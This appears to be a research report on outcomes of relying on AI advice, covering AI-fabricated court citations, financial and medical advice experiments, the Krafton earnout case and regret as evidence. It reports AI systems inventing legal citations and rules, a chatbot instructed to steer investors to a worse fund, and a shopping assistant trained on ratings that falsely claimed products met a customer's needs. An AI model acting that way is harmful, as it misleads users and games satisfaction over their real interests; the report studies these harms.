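### Have sanctions reduced the number of cases?

In the first three years after *Mata*, publicity and fines didn't stop the number of cases from growing. Manasco wrote in July 2025 that small fines and reprimands were "insufficient deterrents", and Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse. But AI use was also growing quickly, so there might have been even more cases without the sanctions.

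The number of recorded cases has since begun to fall, though the apparent fall is partly due to delay in finding decisions. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions found late. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising for a while.

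Even so, the fall from the first quarter to the third looks real, although it started from a very high level. Before 2026 the database contained about 944 cases. If all of them were from 2025, the quarterly average that year would still be only 236, well below the 376 in the third quarter of 2026.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the fall in cases involving AI errors. This is plausible, because AI use in court seems to be growing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study of civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026. Excluding debt collection, more than a third showed signs of AI use. But the errors may also have become harder to notice. Elrod observed that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases, and a busy judge is more likely to miss these than a case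 that doesn't exist.

There is little sign that the fall has been larger among lawyers. It should be if sanctions were the main reason for it, because lawyers face heavier fines and can lose their licences. Lawyers accounted for 40% of the US cases in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026, and a comparison of Langham's and Vaquill's counts suggests that they made up about two in five of those added between July and October. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people in that time, which would hide a deterrent effect. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

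The threat may also be weaker than the headlines suggest. Courts imposed a payment in 19% of the US cases from 2025 but in only 9% of those from January to July 2026. Some of the newer cases were probably still awaiting a final decision, so the second figure may rise. But judges disagree about how strict to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which one judge counted "an astonishing number" of false citations and wanted to punish the lawyer, while his colleagues only gave a reminder to be careful.

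## What happens when people stake money or health on AI advice?

AI advice about money tends to be good on general habits, such as saving more and spreading risk, but unreliable on the exact rules of tax, pensions and debt. People follow bad advice about as readily as good advice. In one experiment, almost two thirds of investors chose the worse of two funds after a chatbot promoted it, compared with just over a third of investors who had no advice. A large health trial found that chatbots could usually identify an illness from a written description, but did not help ordinary people do so.

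### Stated preferences and real investments

Many people would rather take financial advice from a person than from an AI. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, tested whether this preference matters when money is at stake. Musso and Andreas Kappes ran two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, using an investment game with real payouts. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from either an AI or a human, and could then change the amount.

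On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), the average was 56.78, slightly on the human side. Musso measured how far the advice moved people with a standard formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) ÷ (advised amount − first amount)

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.43, so someone who planned to invest £40 and was advised to invest £80 would typically invest about £57. People gave AI and human advice about the same weight, except that those who strongly preferred one kind of adviser followed that kind more.

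A weight of 0.43 means people stayed closer to their own figure than to the adviser's, which is well short of the surrender that Shaw and Nave describe. But these people had chosen their figure before they saw any advice, and people who ask a chatbot where to put their savings often haven't formed their own view first.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants in three paid experiments, 1,176 people in total, followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser, which suggests that asking people whose advice they trust is a poor way to predict whose advice they will follow.

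Trusting an adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ, possibly because people already have a view about how much they want to give to charity, while few have a firm opinion about which fund to buy.

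### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

To measure how much harm bad advice does, researchers need a decision with a clearly wrong answer. Most investment decisions don't have one, because a risky fund may turn out well. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) therefore offered 2,100 people two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees.

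Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest each time. They then chose a provider. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. If *x* is the amount invested each time and *G* is the total growth of the index, the investor ends up with:

- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G* from provider A
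- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G* from provider B

Because *G* is the same for both providers, market performance doesn't affect which one pays more. A pays more when *x* is below about 66.7, and B pays more when it is above that. Someone investing 100 units keeps 89.2 after fees with A and 91.2 with B, before any growth. The experiment took place online, so anyone with a calculator could have worked this out in a minute.

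The adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers asked it which provider was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. In the experiment, they told it to promote one of the two, chosen at random, and left it to find its own arguments. Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Another group talked to a human adviser who earned a commission for selling one of the funds.

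| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore did slightly more harm when it promoted the worse fund than good when it promoted the better one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no reliable difference. Investors did not know which choice earned the bonus, so a more specific warning might have worked better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment in which labelling sponsored products didn't significantly weaken a chatbot's influence either.

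In a smaller additional group, people who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it. The human and AI advisers used similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees. GPT-5 mini rated each conversation for persuasiveness, and its higher ratings for AI advice accounted for a considerable part of the gap in influence. This explanation is tentative because the same model had written the AI advice.

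In Musso's experiments, by contrast, human and AI advice had equal influence. The results may differ because Greubel's chatbot could argue for its advice and answer questions for up to ten messages.

The small stakes are a bigger limitation. With average growth, the wrong fund cost someone investing 100 units about six pence, so people had little reason to check the advice. They may check more carefully when choosing a pension, but they may also find checking harder because real funds differ in more than two fees.

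### How good is AI financial advice?

The Bayreuth chatbot gave bad advice because the researchers told it to. Taha Choukhmane of MIT and three colleagues assessed the advice people get from ordinary chatbots by simulating people who followed it throughout their adult lives.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes how the researchers asked 1,000 people to write prompts explaining their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. They then created virtual people with different incomes, savings and jobs, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash prompts from real people in similar positions, and turned the replies into financial decisions. They repeated this from age 22 to 90, with random events such as job losses.

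The advice brought the virtual people closer to what standard economic models recommend than real people usually get. Most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, invested in diversified share funds and moved towards safer assets as they aged. Many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, about 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings (Blumberg, 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*).

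That comparison favors the AI because the virtual people followed its advice for 68 years, while real people may know they should save more and still not do it. Some of the prompt writers may also have been too young to have saved much. The simulation is good evidence that the advice is sensible, but it can't show how much richer anyone would become by asking for it.

The advice was weaker when people's circumstances changed. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on. This is a mistake because such savings are mainly meant to cover a bad year.

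The models also tended to do too little rebalancing, which means buying and selling to keep a portfolio at its intended level of risk. Suppose someone wants 60% of their money in shares and 40% in bonds. If the shares double in value and the bonds' value doesn't change, shares will make up 75% of the portfolio, and the person will be taking more risk than they chose. More detailed prompts improved the advice on saving and spending, but not on rebalancing. The models recommended that retirees spend their savings too slowly, often because they applied a rule of thumb of withdrawing 3% to 4% a year.

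Results also depended on who wrote the prompts. Virtual people who followed advice based on prompts from people with low financial literacy had nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less at age 60 than those who followed advice based on prompts from people with high literacy. The gap between prompts from people who had never asked an AI about money and prompts from those who had was nearly $100,000 (about 6%).

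Women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less than men's. About two thirds of this gap came from how the prompts were written. The rest arose because the models recommended fewer shares when the same prompt came from a woman. The lower recommendation could be a bias or a reasonable guess about what women want, but a user who hasn't stated a preference can't tell that the advice is based on an assumed one. A woman would also see nothing wrong with the advice because she wouldn't see what a man received.

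Other research on investment advice is also mixed. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 types of investor and found that the portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed ones. Past performance is a generous test, though, because the models may have learned from text written after the period measured.

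King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in another study were more cautious than professional advisers but did little to reduce long-term volatility. By the study's estimate, this caution could cost someone with £100,000 as much as £42,000 in lost growth over two decades. But human advisers' fees offset much of their advantage, so switching from a chatbot to a professional might gain someone far less than that.

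### Exact rules

The least favourable figures come from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about tax, pensions, debt and similar matters, five times each (Chen, 2026, *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*). About 57% of the answers were wrong or incomplete, rising to 88% for complex questions. The best model, a version of Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the questions.

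One model gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. Another wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments wouldn't affect their credit score. Claude invented a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad.

Saturn has a commercial interest in these results and has been pressing the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to regulate AI financial advice. Chen notes this interest but also calls the findings "independently corroborated" by more than a dozen other outlets. Corroborating them would require a separate test, not news stories repeating the company's figures.

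The 57% is also hard to interpret because it combines wrong answers with incomplete ones. An answer that omits a minor exception may do no harm, while an invented exemption could cost someone thousands of pounds. Chen gives no figure for human advisers on the same questions or for people who looked up the answers themselves.

Even so, Saturn's results don't contradict Choukhmane's. Advice to save more and buy a diversified fund is right for most people, so a model can give good advice with little information about the person asking. The tax charge on a particular pension payment depends on details of the rules and of the person's finances, and an error in any one of them may make the whole answer wrong. Tax mistakes are also the easiest for an independent reviewer to catch, because the tax authority publishes its rules, while there is no official source for how much a 40-year-old should hold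 in shares.

### Krafton and the $250 million bonus

A Delaware court ruling describes in unusual detail how someone carried out a chatbot's plan. In 2021, the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough (an earnout). The contract left the two founders and their colleague Ted Gill in operational control, and Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct.

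*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) describes how this arrangement broke down. In May 2025, Krafton forecast that the sequel, *Subnautica 2*, would probably trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, already thought the company had overpaid for the studio, and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

Kim considered firing the three men. On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that this probably wouldn't cancel the earnout, even if Krafton had good cause, and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract but kept looking for a way out of it.

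At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and it wrote him a strategy. Will found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
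| Take control of publishing on Steam, an online games shop | Locked the studio out, so that it couldn't release the game |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence about one founder's work on films |

On 1 July, Krafton fired Gill and the founders, saying they intended to release the game too early. In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and that the new reasons it gave during the lawsuit were pretexts. She reinstated Gill and extended the earnout period by the length of time he had been out of the job.

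The two sides settled that summer, and Gill left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). The studio's staff will receive the full $250 million, according to a Taiwanese news report (楊, 2026, *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕*).

Krafton might have owed the full $250 million even without ChatGPT's advice, so the evidence doesn't show that trusting ChatGPT caused that loss. Its forecast assumed sales of about 1.67 million copies by the end of 2025, and 楊 reports that the game sold more than 4 million after its release in May 2026. The plan clearly led to a lawsuit, a long delay and a public finding that Krafton had broken its word.

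Kim also had a second opinion. Park had warned him about firing the executives before he asked ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's first answer agreed with her. This makes the case a poor fit for the wider sense of action distortion, which requires that nobody independently reviewed the idea. Kim looks more like someone who had a goal, didn't like the first two answers and kept asking until ChatGPT gave him a plan that served that goal.

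Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout, so nobody can now tell how hard he had to push ChatGPT for help. The conversations might also have shown whether ChatGPT warned him that the plan could break the contract. Will's ruling doesn't depend on this, because the contract bound Krafton regardless of who thought of the plan.

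### What gets lost between patients and chatbots

Most people who ask an AI about their health have no one like Park to warn them. They also have to describe their problem well enough to get a useful answer. A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford tested whether people can do this.

In a study, nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother felt constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search or their own judgment.

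The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Bean and colleagues report the results in *Nature Medicine*.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The two columns suggest different problems. The models nearly always identified the illness when given the whole scenario, but participants using them did so at least 60 percentage points less often, so that accuracy was lost somewhere in the conversation. The models alone chose the right next step only a little more than half the time, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the answer exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

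The researchers found that participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. For example, someone might report a bad headache but not how suddenly it started, which is one of the first things a doctor would ask. Small changes in wording also produced very different answers. Chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, so a participant could receive the right diagnosis and still pick a wrong one from the list.

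An independent review would help with the last of these problems but not necessarily with the first. If a patient leaves out the same detail when asking a friend or searching online, the second answer may be wrong for the same reason. A doctor is a better check partly because the doctor decides which questions to ask.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Her conclusion was fair for the models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024). Current models know more medicine and may ask for more of the details that patients don't think to mention. Higher medical exam scores wouldn't show that they ask for these details, since the 2024 models also did well on the written scenarios.

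The participants weren't ill, either. A real patient can notice a new symptom during the conversation and has much more reason to get the answer right, but may be in pain or too frightened to think clearly.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In one of the best-known cases of harm from AI health advice, a 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations and stayed for three weeks.

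Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't establish what he had asked, which version he had used or whether it had warned him. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, which is true in some cleaning products. ChatGPT may have been answering a question about chemistry, and he later applied the answer to his diet.

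When the doctors asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man could have received a similar answer, but this test doesn't show that he did. A single case also can't show how often AI advice poisons people. It does show how a sentence that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another, a difference that a pharmacist or doctor would probably have spotted at once.

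### How money and health compare

Financial mistakes can stay hidden for much longer than most medical ones. If £100,000 grows at 4.1% a year for 20 years instead of 5%, the investor ends up about £42,000 worse off, the largest loss in the King's College London estimate. But a gap of 0.9 percentage points is almost impossible to notice in any one year. Someone who chose the worse of the two Bayreuth funds could still have made a good profit and felt pleased with the advice.

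Watching the results may not help people judge the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* found that seeing interim investment results distracted people from the quality of the recommendation. People usually discover errors about rules sooner, for example when they receive a bill for a tax charge.

Health errors vary more in how quickly they cause harm. A severe headache can become an emergency within hours, while the bromide took months to put the man in hospital. His illness also made the error harder to find, because it led him to blame his neighbour.

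People can stop most bad treatments and sell most bad investments, but neither undoes the damage already done, and no compensation could make up for a missed medical emergency. Investors may expect more protection than they have. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports on an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. In the survey, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on an AI's output, and 32% thought they could get compensation if its advice went wrong. The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots.

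Many medical treatments require a professional's agreement, a safeguard that personal finance mostly lacks. A chatbot can recommend an operation, but a surgeon still has to decide to perform it. This protects people much better against advice to do something than against advice to do nothing. Nobody needs approval to stay at home with chest pain, or to skip a medical visit because of AI advice, as 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey did. The safeguard also didn't protect the man who ate bromide, because he could buy it without a prescription.

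People can often act on AI financial advice within minutes through an app. Some companies also involve human advisors. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) gives the example of Vanguard Personal Advisor, which combines AI-based advice with access to human experts, and notes that European law promotes human involvement in AI-based services. These arrangements do little for someone who asks a general chatbot and then places the order alone.

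A professional also has to examine the advice for this to work. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which adding a human adviser to AI advice made customers more willing to follow it. That helps if the adviser has caught the mistakes, but otherwise customers trust a bad recommendation more. Krafton's legal department was involved throughout and wrote the letter of demands.

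## Does later regret show that the advice was bad?

Regret alone doesn't show that advice was bad, because people tend to regret acts that turn out badly, and even sound advice can lead to a bad outcome. Bad advice can also turn out well, and some people who act on false beliefs never regret it. Regret is better evidence when someone objects to how they decided, or says the act didn't express what they wanted, than when they only dislike the result.

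### Regretting the result and regretting the decision

*A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) defines regret as what people feel when they realise or imagine that things would now be better if they had decided differently. Regret differs from disappointment because it involves self-blame. In an example the paper borrows, the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's tooth, and the child is disappointed while the parents feel regret.

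Connolly and Zeelenberg's *Regret in decision making* divides regret about a decision into two parts. One comes from comparing the outcome with what another choice might have brought. The other is the feeling of having chosen badly, which can occur even when nothing went wrong. Someone who drives home slightly drunk and arrives safely may still regret it the next morning. Similarly, someone who resigns with a letter an AI wrote and soon finds a better job may still wish they had thought the decision through themselves.

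People feel less regret when they can justify their decision. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe research in which consumers who switched products and got a bad result regretted it less if a bad experience with the old product had given them a reason to switch. Similarly, a person who showed a draft to a friend has a justification, so they may regret a bad result less even if the friend missed the mistake. Comparing regret between people who checked and people who didn't would then make checking look more effective than it is.

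Using AI may have the opposite effect. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues that people may be more likely to regret a poor outcome if they relied on an opaque AI model, because they can't explain the decision. In both cases, the amount of regret changes even though the advice is the same.

### Good and bad advice, good and bad luck

Suppose someone asks an AI where to invest savings they won't need for 20 years, and looks at the result after one year.

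| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice:** buy a cheap, diversified share fund | The fund rises 15%. They are pleased, with good reason. | Markets crash and the fund loses 20%. They regret advice that was right when they got it. |
| **Unsound advice:** put everything into one company | The shares double. They are delighted and ask for another tip. | The company fails. They regret the advice, with good reason. |

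Both people in the right-hand column are likely to feel regret, although only one got bad advice. The person whose single company did well has the most to learn, but the least reason to suspect that the advice was bad. The response to a message can be misleading in the same way, since an ex-partner may block someone who sends a fair and honest apology, or be charmed by one that misstates the sender's feelings.

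Lottery experiments show that luck affects how people rate their own decisions. In one described by Zeelenberg and Pieters, people chose between pairs of lotteries, then learned what they had won and what the other lottery would have paid. Both results affected their ratings, although nobody could have known either in advance. The effect may well be stronger with AI advice, because people can usually see how things turned out but may need an expert to tell them whether the advice was sound.

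Later regret is some evidence that the advice was bad, but people can also regret sound advice that turned out badly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people act on AI advice, and it is unsound for 100 of them. Sound advice turns out badly 10% of the time and unsound advice 40% of the time. If everyone with a bad outcome feels regret and nobody else does, 90 people regret following sound advice and 40 regret following unsound advice. Regret then raises the chance that the advice was unsound from 10% to 31%, but 60 of the 100 people who got unsound advice have no regrets.

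Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid counting bad luck as actualized action distortion. In their rating schema, they write that "regret alone is insufficient" and exclude choices that people made for themselves and that turned out poorly. But their examples of qualifying statements include "My family is upset with me because I said what you suggested", which might only be a complaint about the result. "It wasn't me" is better evidence that the act itself was wrong for the person, though someone who got a warm reply to the message would have had less reason to disown it.

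### Regret changes over time

The answer also depends on when researchers ask. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) starts from an older experiment about two investors who each ended up $1,200 worse off than they could have been. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but hadn't. 92% of people thought the one who had switched would feel more regret.

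When Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults and asked about their lives, 75% said they regretted the things they hadn't done more than the things they had. In a further study, 77 people described 213 regrets. Of the regrets about events within the person's control, 63% concerned a failure to act. The researchers concluded that people regret their actions more at first, but their failures to act more in the long run. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman later found in *Varieties of regret* that regretted actions mainly provoke "hot" emotions such as anger.

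The pattern may be weaker than these figures suggest. A 2022 replication attempt by Yeung and Feldman supported the original findings in three studies, with smaller effects, but not in a fourth, according to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

The messages that Claude users regretted at once fit the early kind of regret. An AI can also persuade someone to stay in a job, leave money in a savings account or put off seeing a doctor. Regret about such decisions may take years to develop, and by then the person may not remember that an AI was involved. Asking people about regret soon after a conversation therefore probably gives too much weight to advice to act and too little to advice to wait.

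### What users' ratings show

Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in several groups of conversations with the share among all rated conversations.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the baseline |
| Actualized reality distortion | Above the baseline |
| Actualized value judgment distortion | Well below the baseline |
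| Actualized action distortion | Well below the baseline |

The first row suggests that people like being told what to do or given a finished script, at least at the time. Some of that approval may be deserved, because the AI may have written exactly what the user wanted to say.

The low ratings for actualized action distortion are weaker evidence of bad advice than they seem. Conversations are in that group because the user expressed regret or resentment, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The ratings therefore mostly reflect the unhappiness used to select the conversations.

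The result for reality distortion is more informative because that category doesn't require regret. Users in this category had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by filing documents, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs, and as a group they rated their conversations favourably. A measure based on regret would miss nearly all of them, even though some had lost money or damaged their relationships.

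Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic says the ratings probably over-represent both very good and very bad experiences. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked one part while a different part caused trouble. These users also weren't asked to rate a more cautious answer to the same question, so the data can't show that they would have liked it less. However, the pattern was consistent across topics.

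In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from customers played by another AI model. When the customers gave ratings straight after each conversation, before they knew whether the purchase was any good, their satisfaction rose during training while they got steadily worse value. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. When the customers gave ratings after learning more about what they had bought, satisfaction and value rose together. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people are satisfied with advice that serves them badly.

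### Is regret a good criterion?

The best argument for using regret is that it leaves the judgment to the person whose life it is, which fits Sharma and colleagues' view that values are personal. People also seem to regret mostly their own decisions. Only 10 of the 213 regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected concerned events outside the person's control.

People who look back on a decision know things they didn't know when they made it. A sender who has read a furious reply may feel that the message was obviously too harsh, even if everyone thought it was fair before it was sent.

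Regret also depends on whom people blame. *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, by Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan, described people who had identical gains or losses, some through their own choice and others not, and found that having made the choice did not affect ratings of how happy they would be. When Zeelenberg (1998) repeated the design and asked about regret directly, people's own choices did produce more regret, while bad outcomes assigned by a computer produced more disappointment. The computer gave no advice, but the result suggests that someone who feels the AI made the decision may be disappointed or angry rather than regretful. Sharma and colleagues capture some of these cases by counting resentment as well as regret.

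Blaming the adviser can be an excuse. In *Would I regret being different* (2025), participants considered a new employee's choice between consulting an AI and a human expert. They expressed regret more often when the choice was the AI, whether or not using AI was the norm. Many explained the choice by saying they had overestimated the AI or the expert. Other people may accept such excuses almost as readily for an AI as for a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), observers judged people who had followed selfish advice, using a scale where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser. The average score was 35.7 for AI advisers and 37.8 for human advisers.

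Many people who feel regret won't mention it to the chatbot. Zeelenberg and Pieters report that among dissatisfied customers, regret predicted switching to another company, while disappointment predicted complaining. If chatbot users behave similarly, those who blame themselves will tend to leave without complaining, and transcripts will overrepresent those who blame the AI.

Regret compares what happened with an imagined alternative. Someone whose ex-partner blocked them may imagine a reconciliation that no message would have brought about. Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, reports on experiments suggesting that people may feel less regret when they can see what the other option would have led to. In ordinary life people can almost never see this, so they don't know how they would have done without the AI.

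These objections matter more for errors anyone can look up, such as invented court cases or wrong tax rules, than for action distortion in the narrow sense, where nobody else is well placed to judge.

### Does following AI advice usually do harm?

The UK trial of everyday advice by Luettgau and colleagues helps test whether following AI advice usually ends badly, as stories of regret can suggest. It tracked everyone who took part, not only those with a complaint. About three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot later followed its advice. If following the advice had usually harmed people, this group's average well-being should have fallen below that of the people who discussed a hobby. The group felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

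Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid people who got worse. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of people in each group got markedly worse, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. Later regret could therefore be misleading evidence that advice was bad. If 7% of the roughly 1,500 people who followed advice about a problem got worse, about 100 people could have blamed the chatbot for a decline that was just as common among people who had talked about hobbies.

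The trial doesn't show that AI advice is safe, since each person had only one conversation and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies. A serious harm that affected one person in 500 would have involved about four people, too few to notice. The trial also lacked a group that got no AI advice. Well-being doesn't show whether people acted on their values, since a person can feel fine after sending a message that misrepresents them.

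### What a better measure would record

A better measure would start before the AI gives its answer, because people can't reliably reconstruct afterwards what they wanted or would have done.

| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI answers | What the person wants, and what they would do without advice | Gives the result something to be compared with besides an imagined alternative |
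| Before they act | The exact advice, any check they made, and how they expect things to turn out | Separates unreviewed actions from reviewed ones |
| Within a few days | What they did, what happened, and whether the act expressed what they wanted | Catches early regret about messages and other quick decisions |
| After six months, and again after several years | The same questions, including about things they decided not to do | Catches slow losses and regret about waiting |

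At each follow-up, researchers would ask separately whether the person wishes things had turned out differently and whether, knowing only what they knew then, they would make the same decision again. Someone whose diversified fund fell in a crash could answer yes to both.

When advice can be right or wrong, an expert who doesn't know the outcome should also judge whether it was sound when the person received it. This would identify bad advice that people don't regret, as with an investor who put everything into one company and got lucky, or a believer who has never had doubts. When a decision depends on the person's values, the expert could check the facts, but a note the person wrote before the conversation would be the better standard.

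Sharma and colleagues also call for randomised trials. A trial could assign some people to consult an AI about a real decision and others to decide as they normally would, then ask both groups the same questions. If the groups are large enough, good and bad luck should be about equally common in both, so a lasting difference in regret would be much stronger evidence about the advice than any one person's regret.

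## When is a check worth its cost, and can a second AI do it?

A check is worth making when the losses it prevents outweigh, on average, the time it takes and the good advice it wrongly rejects. This favours checking decisions that are large or hard to undo and skipping most small ones. A review by a second AI takes little time or money, but the second AI tends to miss the same errors as the first, so opening the source that the first AI cited is usually a better check.

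### The cost rule

Suppose someone is deciding whether to review an AI recommendation before acting on it. Six quantities matter.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that the recommendation is wrong |
| *L* | The loss from carrying out a wrong recommendation |
| *d* | The catch rate: the share of wrong recommendations that the review stops |
| *f* | The false rejection rate: the share of right recommendations that the review wrongly stops |
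| *B* | The benefit lost when the review stops a right recommendation |
| *c* | The cost of the review, including time |

If the recommendation is wrong, the review catches it with probability *d* and saves *L*, so the average saving is *p·d·L*. If the recommendation is right, the review wrongly stops it with probability *f* and loses *B*, an average loss of (1 − *p*)·*f·B*. The person spends *c* either way. The check therefore pays when:

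*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

The figures in the next two examples are illustrative. Someone is about to follow AI advice on a £10,000 decision. The advice has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case they would lose the whole amount. A £50 review would catch 60% of errors but would also stop 5% of good recommendations, each worth £1,000. On average, the review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × £10,000 = £300 and costs £50 + 0.95 × 0.05 × £1,000 = £97.50, so it is well worth doing.

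In a routine email, a mistake might do about £20 of damage. With the same error and catch rates, a check saves 60p on average. That isn't worth two minutes of work to anyone who values their time at more than £18 an hour, even before counting the delay to good emails.

The rule uses averages, so it understates the case for checking when a loss would be ruinous. Losing £10,000 may be a setback for one investor but wipe out another's savings. A sent message has no market price, but you can roughly estimate *L* by asking what you would pay to take it back.

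*L* also depends on whether the buyer can reverse the decision. Suppose the £10,000 buys a training course that the buyer can cancel within 14 days for £100, and the buyer has an 80% chance of noticing a mistake in that time. *L* falls to 0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,080. The check now saves only £62.40, so it is no longer worth its cost. The chance of noticing matters as much as the right to cancel, so being able to sell a badly chosen fund helps little if the buyer doesn't notice its cost for 20 years.

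*B* should include the delay that a check causes. If an AI correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, spending an hour getting a second opinion could do far more harm than acting without one.

### What happens as AI makes fewer errors

When errors are rarer, a check saves less but costs almost the same. In the first example, the £50 review costs more than it saves on average once the chance of an error falls below about 1.7%. The table shows the smallest loss that would justify a check at different error rates. It compares that review with a £1 lookup that catches the same share of errors and never rejects good advice.

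| Chance that the advice is wrong | Smallest loss worth the £50 review | Smallest loss worth the £1 lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £3,250 | £33 |
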